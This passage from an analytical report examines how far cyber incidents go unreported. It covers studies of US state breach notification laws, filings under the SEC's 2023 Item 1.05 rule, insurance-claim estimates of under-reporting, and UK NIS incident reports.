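Comparing each state with itself over time avoids the assumption that all states have the same breach rate. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) does this for the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 2005 to 2019, using the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's database. Its difference-in-differences design compares the change in recorded breaches in a state that has just passed a law with the change over the same years in states that have not. Anything that affects all states equally, such as a nationwide wave of attacks, should cancel out.

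The study found no detectable effect on the number of breaches or exposed records. After a state passed a law, its breach count was about 4% lower than expected from the comparison states, with a 95% interval from 24% lower to 21% higher. The results were similar for hacking, for employee error, for laws that let consumers sue, and for breaches the database took from sources other than attorneys general.

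Vaaler and Greenwood call this a precisely estimated null, meaning that the data can rule out any effect of a meaningful size. The interval is too wide for that, since a fall of a quarter or a rise of a fifth would matter. Their test of precision also looks wrong, because it compares a coefficient of −0.039 with a smallest meaningful change of 6.75 breaches per state per year. Coefficients from their kind of regression normally measure the change in the logarithm of the count, so a coefficient of 6.75 would mean an increase of more than 800-fold, and almost any result would pass the test.

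Even a precise estimate that a law had no effect on the reported count would be ambiguous, because that count is the number of breaches multiplied by the share that companies report. The law might have changed neither, or it might have led companies both to report a larger share of their breaches and to protect their data better. Suppose a state has 100 breaches a year and companies report 40% of them. If a law reduces breaches to 80 and raises the share reported to 50%, the count is 40 both before and after.

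Vaaler and Greenwood consider a version of this in a footnote, where increased reporting in a state's data offsets a fall in breaches. They dismiss it as highly unlikely because the two changes would have to match precisely, but their interval is so wide that a rough match would be enough. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, uses identity theft as its outcome instead of breach counts, because many breaches enter the statistics only after a law forces companies to disclose them.

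Some evidence suggests that the laws do improve security. Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, found that individual firms had significantly fewer breaches after a notification law took effect. Firms subject to a law were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls. Better reporting would raise the number of known breaches, so a fall in that number suggests that the true number fell by more. If the true number fell across many firms, Vaaler and Greenwood's flat count would imply that companies were reporting a larger share of their breaches.

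The design may also have been unable to detect an effect on reporting. The database begins in 2005, two years after California's law took effect and the same year that 11 other states' laws did, so it has no "before" period for these states. The remaining states were poor controls for one another because a company in a state without a law still had to notify its customers in states that had one. Many companies in the comparison group were therefore already notifying customers.

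Bisogni and Asghari (2020), in *More Than a Suspect*, tried the same design on 8,171 breaches from 2005 to 2017 and judged it unsuitable. Their estimate of the effect of passing a law ranged from a 32% fall to a 52% rise. The method requires breach counts to move in parallel across states before the laws, and they found that the counts had not, whereas Vaaler and Greenwood saw no clear violation. They used a multilevel Bayesian model instead, which gives each state its own baseline but pulls the baselines towards a common average to reduce the influence of random variation in any one state.

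With this model, known breaches rose by 11% after a state passed a law, give or take 12 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero. When the attorney general published letters, they rose by 28%, give or take 12 points. This probably estimates the effect of publication better than the earlier 43%, because the data include years before the states began publishing. But Bisogni and Asghari used the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's list up to 2012 and the Identity Theft Resource Center's from 2013, which had 37% more breaches for the later years. If the Resource Center checked attorneys general's websites especially thoroughly, part of the 28% comes from the change of list.

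An 11% rise after a new state law is compatible with a sixfold rise after Australia's national one. Australia's regulator counts confidential reports, while the US lists contain only breaches that became public. Australia's law was also the first general duty to report that most organisations there had faced. Missouri's and Texas's laws took effect in 2009, and according to Bisogni and Asghari, 40 states with 84% of US firms already had laws by 2008. Large companies often find it simpler to apply the strictest state's rules everywhere. Bisogni and Asghari call this the California effect. Once a company does this, another state's law leads it to send few additional notification letters.

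If this explanation is right, the effect of passing a law should have been larger in the early years. A working paper by Nieuwesteeg, which Vaaler and Greenwood cite, used the same database and did find a significant rise in notifications between 2005 and 2012. But the biggest change probably came with California's law in 2003 and the ChoicePoint affair in early 2005, and none of these studies has a usable count from before then.

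### Identity theft as a different outcome

Identity theft measures harm to consumers, and it can fall without any change in the number of breaches if people who receive a notification letter close their accounts in time. For 2002 to 2009, Romanosky and colleagues estimated a reduction of roughly 6%, but only in identity theft caused by breaches. For 2005 to 2017, Bisogni and Asghari estimated a 2.5% reduction in all identity theft, with a margin of error that includes zero. Vaaler and Greenwood found a reduction up to 2010 but none over the whole period to 2019.

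Individual provisions may matter more than the basic duty to notify. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari) estimates that requiring companies to notify a state regulator reduced identity-theft reports by about 10%, while requiring notice even of low-risk breaches increased them by about 5%. The increase may reflect more reporting rather than more theft. The data are consumer complaints to the FTC, and a breach letter could prompt someone to check their accounts and complain about a fraud they would otherwise have missed or ignored. Because these figures depend on what consumers notice and report, they cannot show how many breaches companies conceal.

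### How reporting delays distort the trend

Insurers call a breach that has happened but has not yet reached an official list "incurred but not reported". Avanzi and colleagues estimated the number of such breaches in eight states whose attorneys general publish the dates of both the breach and the report. They arranged the breaches in a table, with a row for each quarter in which breaches occurred and a column for the number of quarters until they were reported. The recent rows have gaps, which they filled using the pattern in the older, complete rows, while allowing for gradual changes in that pattern.

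Within a year, companies had reported about 80% of breaches that affected at least 500 residents, and within a year and a half they had reported 90%. They reported smaller breaches sooner, but delays grew in most states. Indiana's attorney general received 80% of reports of small breaches within two quarters for breaches that occurred between 2014 and late 2017, but by mid-2021 this took four quarters. Across the states, the share of breaches that companies reported in the quarter they occurred fell from more than 30% in 2017 to less than 15% in 2021. Most states do not publish the date of discovery, so it is unclear whether companies became slower to notice breaches or slower to report them.

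Reporting delays can make a rise in breaches look like a fall. Suppose 100 breaches occur in one year and 110 in the next, and a researcher downloads the list when it includes all of the first year's breaches but only 80% of the second's. The list shows a fall from 100 to 88. Avanzi and colleagues found that breaches appear to decline after 2020 in the raw data, but that the number rose in every state once they added the estimated missing reports.

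Delays also make it harder to compare the years before and after a new law. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's data do not include when a breach occurred, so a breach from the year before a law can be counted in the year after. Vaaler and Greenwood would still see a large and lasting effect, but it would look more gradual. According to Avanzi and colleagues, the database also contains few breaches reported after 2018, so it has almost no data from after the laws in Alabama and South Dakota, the last two states to pass them.

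Public lists can also grow because they draw on more sources. California began requiring reports to its attorney general in 2012 and Washington did so in 2015, and each change gave national lists a new source. Almost 10% of the breaches listed by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse came from California's attorney general. The states' reports also differed in the size of the breaches they covered. Indiana requires a report of every breach affecting a resident, and only 7% of its published breaches affected more than 500 residents. The share was 90% in Washington, which required reports only above that size. A national total that combines such lists will change whenever a state with a low threshold starts or stops publishing, even if the number of breaches stays the same.

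The number of breaches listed by the Identity Theft Resource Center almost quadrupled, from 421 in 2011 to 1,579 in 2017. Bisogni and Asghari estimated that known breaches grew by about 14% a year between 2005 and 2017, after adjusting for changes in the law, but they could not tell how much of this came from more attacks and how much from better detection. In the states that Avanzi and colleagues studied, where the reporting rules stayed constant, the number of breaches was relatively stable until 2020. Much of the growth in the national lists before then probably came from their compilers being able to find more breaches.

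## What US public companies disclosed under the SEC's 2023 rule

The SEC's 2023 rule makes public companies disclose cyber incidents that are material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. State notification laws protect people whose personal data has been exposed, but the SEC's rule also covers attacks that halt production or destroy records without exposing anyone's data. The SEC's paperwork estimate allowed for 200 such filings a year, but only 26 companies made one in almost 14 months. Reports of incidents, including voluntary disclosures, rose by about 60% in the first year, compared with sixfold rises in Australia and Canada.

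### From guidance to a deadline

Even before the 2023 rule, a public company could be required to tell investors about a cyberattack. In 2011, SEC staff issued guidance on how existing disclosure requirements applied to cybersecurity. Those requirements did not mention cybersecurity, but a company describing its risks or legal disputes might have to include an incident to avoid misleading investors. In 2018, the commissioners issued guidance that repeated these points and encouraged companies to report material incidents promptly on Form 8-K, the form for news that cannot wait for the next quarterly or annual report. Neither document set a deadline. Disclosure was therefore somewhere between voluntary and mandatory, so one would expect the 2023 rule to change less than the Australian and Canadian laws did.

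In the release adopting the rule, the SEC (2023) concluded that companies were still disclosing too little. Some reported incidents on Form 8-K, some in annual reports, and others only on a website or in a press release. In 2021, public companies took an average of 80 days to disclose a breach after discovering it. The SEC cited research by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne on attacks that companies had kept quiet, and gave a plausible motive for withholding them, which is that managers expect bad news to lower the share price. When a company disclosed no incidents, investors could not tell whether any had occurred.

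The rule added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K. A company that judges an incident material must describe its nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact on the business. The filing is due four business days after the company makes that judgement, regardless of when it discovered the incident. To stop companies from putting off the judgement, the SEC requires them to make it "without unreasonable delay". Postponing the meeting of a board committee that has to decide would count as unreasonable, as would rewriting internal procedures during an incident to prolong the assessment.

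The rule defines an incident broadly, as any unauthorised occurrence that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information systems the company owns or uses, so a supplier's breach can count. However, the materiality test excludes most incidents from disclosure. Under Supreme Court precedent, a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to think it important, or if it would significantly change investors' overall picture. The SEC declined to set a dollar threshold because an attack that costs little may still badly damage a company's reputation. Companies are supposed to resolve doubtful cases in favour of investors.

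The SEC narrowed its original proposal in two ways that affect the count. It dropped a requirement to report unrelated small incidents that become material when added together, so companies have to combine only a series of related ones. It also required less detail after many companies objected that a filing could tip off the attacker or show others how to get in.

A company can delay a filing only if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and tells the SEC so in writing. An ordinary police investigation doesn't justify a delay, although it can delay a notice under California's 2002 law. The Attorney General can delay a filing for up to 30 days, then for another 30, and in extraordinary circumstances for a final 60 on national-security grounds. Any longer delay needs an order from the SEC. Telecommunications companies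 get a separate delay of up to seven business days for certain breaches of customer data.

The rule also limits the consequences of failing to file. A missed Item 1.05 filing does not by itself violate the main anti-fraud provision of securities law, and a company that files late does not lose the right to use a simplified form when it sells new securities. The SEC included these protections because companies have to judge materiality quickly. It can still penalise a company for breaking the rule.

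Most companies had to comply from 18 December 2023, and smaller ones from 15 June 2024. The counts that follow exclude foreign companies listed in the United States because they use a different form, on which they have to report only material incidents they have already disclosed elsewhere.

### What the SEC expected

Among the 71,505 Form 8-Ks that 7,416 companies filed in 2022, SEC staff found 35 that reported material cybersecurity incidents. "Material" is a loose description here, since the release notes that some companies did not say in their 8-Ks whether the incident was material, and others said it was not.

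The release's second baseline is much higher because it counts disclosures through any channel. Public companies disclosed 188 breaches in 2021, up from 131 in 2020 and 28 in 2011, according to the research firm Audit Analytics. Only 43% of the 2021 breaches appeared in SEC filings, according to SecureWorld's *New U.S. SEC Cybersecurity Rules Require Prompt Disclosures*. If that percentage refers to the same 188 breaches, about 81 appeared in SEC filings, presumably many in quarterly or annual reports, and more than 100 became public only in other ways.

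The SEC's figure of 200 filings a year comes from an estimate of paperwork burden, which federal law requires for every new form. The staff multiplied 200 filings by nine hours each. The same number appeared in the March 2022 proposal, and the SEC did not explain its source in the release. It is close to the 188 breaches of 2021, which the SEC cited elsewhere to argue that the overwhelming majority of companies would have nothing to file. The SEC also acknowledged in the release that it did not know which undisclosed incidents the rule would bring out. A total below 200 is weak evidence that companies are breaking the rule, because the number was never a serious forecast of material incidents.

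### The 60% rise

The best-known measure of the rule's effect comes from the law firm Paul Hastings. Its *Michelle Reed Discusses Firm's SEC Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Report With Bloomberg Law* (2024) reports 75 disclosures by 48 companies between 18 December 2023 and 31 October 2024, and a 60% increase in disclosures since the rule took effect. There were 30 incidents in the same period of 2023. The 60% almost certainly compares the 48 companies with those 30 incidents, because a rise from 30 to 75 would be 150%. Many of the other 27 disclosures were probably follow-ups, since *Cyber Disclosure* (2024), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, reports that 42% of the companies issued an update.

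The timing of the rise suggests that the rule caused it. Thirty incidents in ten and a half months is about 34 a year, nearly the same as the SEC's count of 35 filings for 2022. The rate rose to about 55 a year once the rule applied. The SEC and the law firm may have searched for incidents differently, but their figures show no strong upward trend before December 2023.

The size of the rise is much less certain. Taken at face value, the counts of 30 and 48 give a multiplier of 1.6 and a concealed share of 38%. Treating them as independent random counts gives a 95% confidence interval for the multiplier of about 1.0 to 2.5, so the rule might have had almost no effect, or it might have more than doubled the number of reports. The baseline also includes several months after the SEC adopted the rule in July 2023, when some companies may have started disclosing early, and smaller companies had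 to comply for only the last four and a half months of the later period. Both would make the rule's effect look too small, while any growth in attacks would make it look too large.

Some of the new disclosures were also voluntary. The 26th company to use Item 1.05 filed on 11 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *2024 SEC Cybersecurity Rule Updates*, so at most 25 had used it by the end of October. If the two counts are comparable, at least 23 of the 48 companies must have reported under another item of Form 8-K. The 60% increase in disclosures therefore includes incidents that the rule did not require companies to report.

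The rule probably had a clearer effect on speed. Paul Hastings found that 78% of disclosures came within eight days of discovery, while in 2021 the median breach took 56 days to become public. The 2021 figure covers every channel, including slow ones such as annual reports, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement. Still, many companies filed sooner than they had to. *100 Days of Cybersecurity Incident Reporting on Form 8-K* (2024), a review of the first filings by the law firm Debevoise, found that these companies disclosed before working out the financial impact, which the SEC had expected most of them to consider when judging materiality.

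Because companies filed so quickly, their filings lacked information. Fewer than 10% of the disclosures described a material impact. Michelle Reed, who co-wrote the Paul Hastings report, said in CyberScoop's *Study finds ‘significant uptick’ in cybersecurity disclosures to SEC* that companies were probably disclosing very quickly to avoid SEC penalties for delay.

### The move from Item 1.05 to Item 8.01

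Item 1.05 is for incidents a company has judged material, but JD Supra reports that none of the first 25 filings stated a material impact on both operations and financial condition. The companies said that the impact was not material, that they had not yet determined it, or that it would affect only the current quarter. The 26th filing came from a restaurant company after an attack disrupted its online ordering, and even that company had cyber insurance and expected no long-term effect.

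Some of those incidents may have been material for non-financial reasons, such as damage to the company's reputation. But many companies seem to have filed under Item 1.05 as a precaution. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), a law firm's alert to clients, suggests that they were afraid of being second-guessed. A company that files under Item 1.05 within days is hard to accuse of hiding an incident or missing the deadline, even if the incident later turns out to be trivial.

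On 21 May 2024, Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division that reviews company filings, published *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*. Gerding (2024) wrote that Item 1.05 did not expressly prohibit voluntary filings, but the division encouraged companies to use a different item if they had judged an incident immaterial or had not yet decided whether it was material. They could use, for example, Item 8.01, a general heading for other events, under which disclosure is voluntary and has no deadline. If every minor incident appeared under Item 1.05, investors might assume that all of them were serious, or learn to ignore the heading. Gerding was not trying to discourage voluntary disclosure (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC Corporation Finance Chief Addresses Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents*, 2024).

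Companies quickly followed the advice. By 28 March 2024, a little over three months after the rule took effect, 11 companies had filed under Item 1.05, or about three a month. Greenberg Traurig counted only 15 more from April 2024 to February 2025, or about one and a half a month. Over the same ten months, 26 companies disclosed a new incident under Item 8.01. The two law firms' counts agree, since Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) gives a total of 26 companies under Item 1.05 by 11 February 2025, which equals 11 plus 15.

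Filings under Item 1.05 halved after March 2024, mostly because companies disclosed incidents under Item 8.01 instead. Across both items, about four companies a month disclosed new incidents after that date, compared with three a month earlier. Total disclosure may not have grown, since the earlier rate leaves out any companies that used Item 8.01 in the first few months. The first three months are also not a sound baseline for mandatory reporting, because many of the companies that filed then would have used Item 8.01 a few months later.

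Between Gerding's statement and 11 February 2025, 28 companies used Item 8.01, and only three of them later filed under Item 1.05, according to *Cyber Disclosure* (2025), another post on TheCorporateCounsel.net. The rest either decided that the incident was immaterial or never announced a decision.

Debevoise updated its tracker on 21 May 2026. ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity 8-K Disclosure Two-Year Tracker* (2026), an unsigned account of the update, reports that 29 companies filed under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01. Five of these companies filed under both, so the total is 74.

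| Period | Item 1.05 | Item 8.01 | Source of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2023 to 28 March 2024 | 11 | No count | Debevoise |
| April 2024 to February 2025 | 15 | 26 | Greenberg Traurig |
| 18 December 2023 to 11 February 2025 | 26 | 28, from 21 May 2024 only | Debevoise and *Cyber Disclosure* |
| 18 December 2023 to 21 May 2026 | 29 | 50 | ComplianceHub.Wiki, reporting Debevoise's tracker |

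The 2026 figures are surprisingly low. They imply that only three more companies used Item 1.05 in the 15 months after February 2025. At least 51 companies had reported under one item or the other by February 2025, so at most 23 new ones did so in the next 15 months, or about one and a half a month. That would be less than half the earlier rate, and below the number of filings in 2022, before the rule existed.

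Companies may have become less worried about enforcement and stopped volunteering minor incidents. But the tracker may also be incomplete, or ComplianceHub.Wiki's account of it may be wrong. The site presents Gerding's statement as a warning against relying on Item 8.01, when its main purpose was to encourage companies to use that item for incidents they had not judged material. The figures are good enough to show that voluntary filings now outnumber mandatory ones, which the law firms' earlier counts also suggest, but they are not reliable enough to show that disclosure collapsed in 2025.

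### Why there are so few filings

Even the higher counts are small, given that about 7,300 domestic operating companies report to the SEC. The 26 companies that filed under Item 1.05 are about one in 280 of them. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) remarked that there were far fewer filings than one might expect, given the growing risk of ransomware, in which attackers lock up a victim's systems or data and demand payment.

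One possible explanation is that few incidents matter much to investors. The SEC cited a study by Shinichi Kamiya and colleagues in which share prices fell by an average of 0.84% relative to similar companies in the three days after a cyberattack was announced. The average loss in market value was $495 million per attack, but only because the companies were large, worth an average of $58.9 billion. A biotechnology trade group objected that a stock can move by 0.8% on an ordinary day. The SEC replied that the study had subtracted the movement of comparable shares, so the fall was a real effect of the news. The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that a typical attack is important enough to influence an investor's decision.

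Share prices have not fallen much after filings under the new rule either. SecureWorld reports typical falls of around 0.7% after one day and 2.1% after five. These figures cover only incidents that companies chose or felt obliged to disclose, and attacks that stayed secret could have been worse. But if even disclosed incidents usually lower the price by only a percentage point or two, many undisclosed ones could plausibly be immaterial.

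Materiality also depends on the size of the company. CyberScoop quotes Reed as saying that the same breach could happen to two companies and only one of them might have to disclose it. In June 2024, a ransomware attack hit CDK Global, which provides software to car dealers. Its parent company, Brookfield Business Partners, said in July that it did not expect a material impact, despite paying a $25 million ransom. Some car dealerships also disclosed that the attack had hurt their business, but did not call the impact material. An attack can do serious damage across an industry without any single company judging it material to its shareholders.

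Companies may also judge their own incidents leniently, as they may under the risk-of-harm exemption in state laws. Canadian businesses must keep records of the breaches they do not report, but Item 1.05 does not require this. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, as of May 2026 the SEC had not brought any enforcement action specifically over a late or inadequate Item 1.05 filing.

The companies that used Item 8.01 provide only weak evidence that companies judged their own incidents too leniently. About nine in ten of them never filed under Item 1.05, which could mean that they were too lenient or that their incidents were minor. They are also the wrong companies to study, because a company determined to hide an incident would not have volunteered it. Companies' reluctance to call anything material, even after paying a ransom of $25 million, suggests that they read the materiality test narrowly,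 though $25 million may not matter to investors in a large enough company.

A third explanation is that state laws had already forced companies to reveal many of their large breaches. Public companies disclosed 188 breaches in 2021 but filed only 35 Form 8-Ks about incidents in 2022. Much of what the SEC's rule might have revealed about stolen personal data was therefore already public, in letters to customers or notices on state websites. This probably helps explain why the rule raised disclosure by much less than the first national laws did in Australia and Canada. Regulators in those countries also count confidential reports, whereas every Form 8-K is public, so companies have more reason to avoid filing one.

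But state laws do not explain why so few companies use Item 1.05. The rule makes no exception for incidents that are already public, so a company that has notified a million customers of a breach still has to file if the breach is material. If public companies still disclose about 188 breaches a year through all channels, they file under Item 1.05 for only about one in eight. In the other seven cases, the company presumably either decided that the breach was immaterial or should have decided whether it was material but did not.

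State breach notification laws also leave out many of the attacks that could hurt shareholders most. The restaurant company's filing concerned a disruption to online ordering, an attack that need not expose any personal data. The SEC's rule could reveal such incidents even when state laws do not require notice, although customers who cannot place an order will notice that something is wrong.

Companies probably reported few incidents because most are immaterial to a large company, and because the worst thefts of personal data were already being disclosed under state laws. Lenient judgments of materiality probably lower the count further, but the filings cannot show by how much, because they omit both minor incidents and serious ones that companies persuaded themselves not to report. Telling the two apart would require a list of attacks compiled by someone other than the victims, which could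 then be checked against what companies disclosed to investors.

### Requests to repeal the rule

On 10 April 2026, five financial trade associations asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 and Item 106, the part of the 2023 rule that makes companies describe their cybersecurity management in their annual reports (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). The associations include the American Bankers Association and SIFMA, which represents securities firms. They were responding to SEC chair Paul Atkins's request for comment on the agency's wider disclosure rules. If the SEC keeps the two requirements, the associations want it to narrow them and to give companies more legal protection for forward-looking statements about cybersecurity. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) proposes the same changes to the parallel rules for foreign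 companies.

Businesses had opposed the incident requirement since the SEC proposed it in 2022, mainly because they feared that early disclosure would help attackers. Some attackers have since used the rule to blackmail companies. A criminal who knows that a company has failed to report an attack can threaten to expose it. Smith, Reed and colleagues discuss this problem in *SEC Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Report* (2024). Blackmail is a real drawback of the rule, but the threat of exposure also makes attacks harder to hide.

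Item 1.05 was still in force in late May 2026, and the SEC had apparently not proposed any change to it. If the SEC repeals it, companies would presumably go back to the 2018 guidance, with state laws still covering personal data. A sharp fall in filings would then suggest that the rule had been prompting many of them. But filings may not have much further to fall if they had already dropped below their 2022 level, as the latest tracker figures imply.

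## Incidents in other records that companies had not made public

Insurers, police forces and intelligence agencies learn of many cyberattacks that the victims never announce. Comparing their records with public ones gives an estimate of how much goes unreported, even where the law has not changed. The results vary widely. Public databases contain about 3% of all incidents, according to an estimate based on insurance claims, though most of the missing ones are at very small firms. Only about 20% of the victims of one ransomware gang had told the police. In a sample of known attacks on listed US companies, outsiders were the first to reveal nearly half.

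These comparisons produce an under-reporting factor, which is the incident rate in the fuller record divided by the rate in public records. Suppose insurers receive claims for 20 incidents a year per thousand firms of a certain size, while public records show two. The factor is 10, and 90% of the incidents are missing from public records. The comparison is valid only if both records cover the same kinds of organisation and incident over the same period, and they rarely do. The fuller record is also incomplete, because firms don't make claims for intrusions they haven't noticed.

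### What insurers know

A company that hides an attack from the public may still claim for the damage on its insurance. Sangari, Dallal and Whitman (2022), in *Modeling Under-Reporting in Cyber Incidents*, used insurance claims to estimate how many incidents never become public. They worked with Verisk, which builds risk models for insurers, and had data on more than 30,000 US cyber-insurance policies and the claims made on them. They compared these with more than 100,000 US incidents that a data company, Advisen, had collected from news sites, SEC filings and other public sources. They took the number of US companies by revenue and industry from another database.

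Most companies had no incidents, so the researchers averaged across companies with similar revenue to get the number of claims per year of insurance cover and the number of public incidents per company. They fitted a smooth curve to each set of averages and divided the claims curve by the public-incident curve. They then estimated how much this ratio varies with the type of attack and the industry.

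The factor was more than 100 for the smallest companies and approached one for the largest, where nearly every incident that led to a claim also seemed to be public. Sangari and colleagues added up the estimates for companies of all sizes and concluded that public databases contain about 3% of incidents, which gives an overall factor of 33 and a concealed share of 97%.

The 3% figure mainly reflects very small businesses, because most US companies have annual revenue below $1 million. A ransomware attack on a local shop is unlikely to make the news even if the owner talks about it openly. The figure also probably exaggerates how much small firms leave out, because the company database lists far more firms with fewer than 15 employees than the US census does, which makes their rate of public incidents look too low. On the other hand, claims omit any incident that cost less than the policy's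 deductible, the part of a loss the customer pays.

The units may also be wrong. The published formula divides claims by years of cover but divides public incidents only by the number of companies, although the public record spans decades. If the researchers calculated the rates this way, every factor is too low, perhaps by ten times or more, and large companies are much less open than they appear. They may have converted the public figures to annual rates without saying so, but outsiders cannot check because the data are proprietary. The contrast between small and large companies is more reliable, because this error would affect both in the same proportion.

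The adjustments for attack type and industry multiply the factor for a company's revenue:

| Attack type or industry | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| Hacking | 0.76 |
| Social engineering (tricking employees) | 1.59 |
| Ransomware | 5.29 |
| Retail | 0.09 |
| Manufacturing | 0.86 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 1.20 |
| Finance and insurance | 1.49 |
| Wholesale | 4.20 |

For a company whose size gives it a factor of 10, the factor would be about 8 for hacking and about 53 for ransomware. Sangari and colleagues think ransomware is so under-reported because notification laws cover stolen personal data, and an attack that only locks up a company's systems may not trigger them. Similarly, they suggest the figure for retail is low because retailers hold a lot of customer data and so have more legal duties. But the figure is also low for manufacturers, which mostly sell to other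 businesses.

The legal explanation for ransomware is plausible, but other factors could have widened the gap. The public record goes back to a time when ransomware was rare, while the claims are presumably more recent. Some companies also disclose ransomware attacks without calling them that. When Hajizada and Moore searched companies' annual reports for attacks in *On Gaps in Enterprise Cyber Attack Reporting*, they had to use the broad term "cyber" because some reports avoided words such as "ransomware". If a public source describes a ransomware attack only as a data breach, a database may list it as hacking. The size of the gap is also uncertain. When Sangari and colleagues recalculated the ransomware adjustment on random samples of their data, it ranged from 1.1 to 5.5, but even 1.1 was higher than any value in the range for hacking.

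### Whether insured companies are typical

The 3% estimate depends on insured companies having about as many incidents as uninsured ones of the same size. Insured companies could have more, because a company that expects to be attacked has a stronger reason to buy insurance, or fewer, because insurers can refuse applicants with poor security. They may also be better at noticing attacks.

Sangari and colleagues did not test whether their results apply to uninsured companies. They built their model on two-thirds of the data and checked it against the remaining third, which shows how much the results vary by chance. But both parts came from the same set of insurance policies, so neither includes uninsured companies.

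Some of their results suggest that the claims are incomplete or that the insured companies are unusual. In the one-third of the data held back for checking, the factor fell below one for companies with revenue above $100 million. Insured companies of that size made claims less often than companies of that size appeared in public records, which should not happen if insured companies are typical and claim for every incident. The researchers call this a likely statistical anomaly. But large companies often have high deductibles, and those that buy insurance may also be better protected. The factor near one for the largest companies may partly reflect missing claims.

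For retailers, the factor drops below one at a revenue of only about $10 million. Sangari and colleagues suspect this is because they assumed that the effects of revenue and industry can be multiplied together. Since the retail adjustment is 0.09, a typical company with $10 million in revenue would have a factor of about 11, meaning it would make public only about one in 11 of the incidents it claims for.

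### Listed companies in the news and in their own filings

Other evidence conflicts with the insurance study, which suggests that large companies disclose nearly all incidents. Hajizada and Moore found 110 attacks on listed US companies between 2017 and 2022 in Hackmageddon, a list that volunteers compile from news reports. The companies mentioned only 46 of these in their annual reports to the SEC. The SEC's guidance asked them to disclose significant incidents, so some of the other 64 may have been too minor to include.

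The news also missed many attacks. Hajizada and Moore took a random sample of 1,300 companies and found 20 attacks in their annual reports, only five of which were also in Hackmageddon. Hackmageddon listed six other attacks on these companies that were not in their annual reports. Of the 26 attacks in total, 21 appear in only one of the two sources.

The overlap between the two sources can be used to estimate roughly how many attacks both missed, a method biologists use to estimate the size of animal populations. Hackmageddon had five of the 20 attacks in the annual reports, or 25%. If it also recorded 25% of all attacks on these companies, its 11 attacks imply a total of 44, leaving 18 that appear in neither source. With an overlap of only five, this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It is probably too low, because attacks that are hard to hide are likely to appear in both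 sources, as ransomware did in 59% of cases. Attacks that the company kept quiet and no journalist heard about are much less likely to appear in either.

Some attacks missing from both sources may still be public elsewhere. Over the same period, listed companies reported 15 breaches of patient data to the federal health department, which published them all on a government website. Hajizada and Moore found that the companies had not told the SEC about seven of these breaches, so investors reading only annual reports would have missed them.

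### Serious incidents known to Britain's cyber agency

The UK's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations require operators of essential services, such as hospitals, railways and water companies, to report incidents that significantly disrupt those services. Some digital service providers have a similar duty. Each sector's reports go to a different authority, which passes them on to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ is exempt from freedom of information law, so Ali and Hicks sent 22 requests to the sector authorities for *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026). They counted 103 reports for 2024, of which 30 concerned cybersecurity.

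The National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps organisations deal with attacks, classed 89 incidents as significant or highly significant in the year to August 2024. Ali and Hicks, whose research the centre funded, infer that the regulations may miss about two-thirds of serious incidents.

However, the 30 and the 89 come from different populations, and nobody has checked which incidents appear in both. The centre also helps government bodies and large companies that the NIS Regulations do not cover. It can learn of attacks from intelligence as well as from victims, so some of the 89 may have been attacks that the victim had not noticed. The two counts cover 12-month periods that overlap by only eight months.

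The biggest difference is probably what counts as an incident. The NIS Regulations apply when an attack disrupts a service, but a spy can copy files without disrupting it. In RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, says it dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026. The centre believes about 75% had links to foreign states. Many of those intruders presumably wanted secrets or future access, so their victims would often have had nothing to report under the Regulations. In 2024, the authority for the energy sector in England, Scotland and Wales received no NIS reports.

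The 30 reports also represent fewer than 30 attacks. Five came from Scottish health boards affected by one breach at a supplier, SMS-Teknik. Eight came from Northern Ireland, where the Department of Finance said that none involved a direct attack on the organisation reporting it. At least one of the two reports on digital infrastructure was voluntary. Counting the five Scottish reports as one and excluding the Northern Irish and voluntary reports leaves at most 17. On that count, the regulations would capture even less of what the centre sees, but this would not show that any operator had broken the law by keeping quiet.

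Ali and Hicks argue that the true gap is probably larger because the centre's count of serious incidents rose from 89 to 204 the following year. But they have no NIS reports from that year to compare with the 204. The total number of incidents the centre handled also barely changed, from 430 to 429 (the second figure is from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK*). Attacks may have become more serious, or the centre may have started rating similar attacks as more serious.

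Some organisations report more than the law requires. The health department for England received 54 reports in 2024, of which six met the legal threshold. Five of the six were ransomware attacks and the other was a power cut. The department did not say how many of the remaining 48 involved cyberattacks, so it is unclear how much they reveal about hidden attacks. A government bill introduced in November 2025 would widen the legal definition of a reportable incident to include events that could cause harm but have not yet done so, which should make organisations report more intrusions.

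### The victims of the Hive gang

Criminals' records avoid some of the problems with the British comparison, because they list victims whether or not the victims told anyone. In July 2022, the FBI secretly gained access to the control panel of Hive, a ransomware gang that had attacked more than 1,500 organisations in over 80 countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. For seven months the FBI watched the attacks and gave victims the keys to unlock their data.

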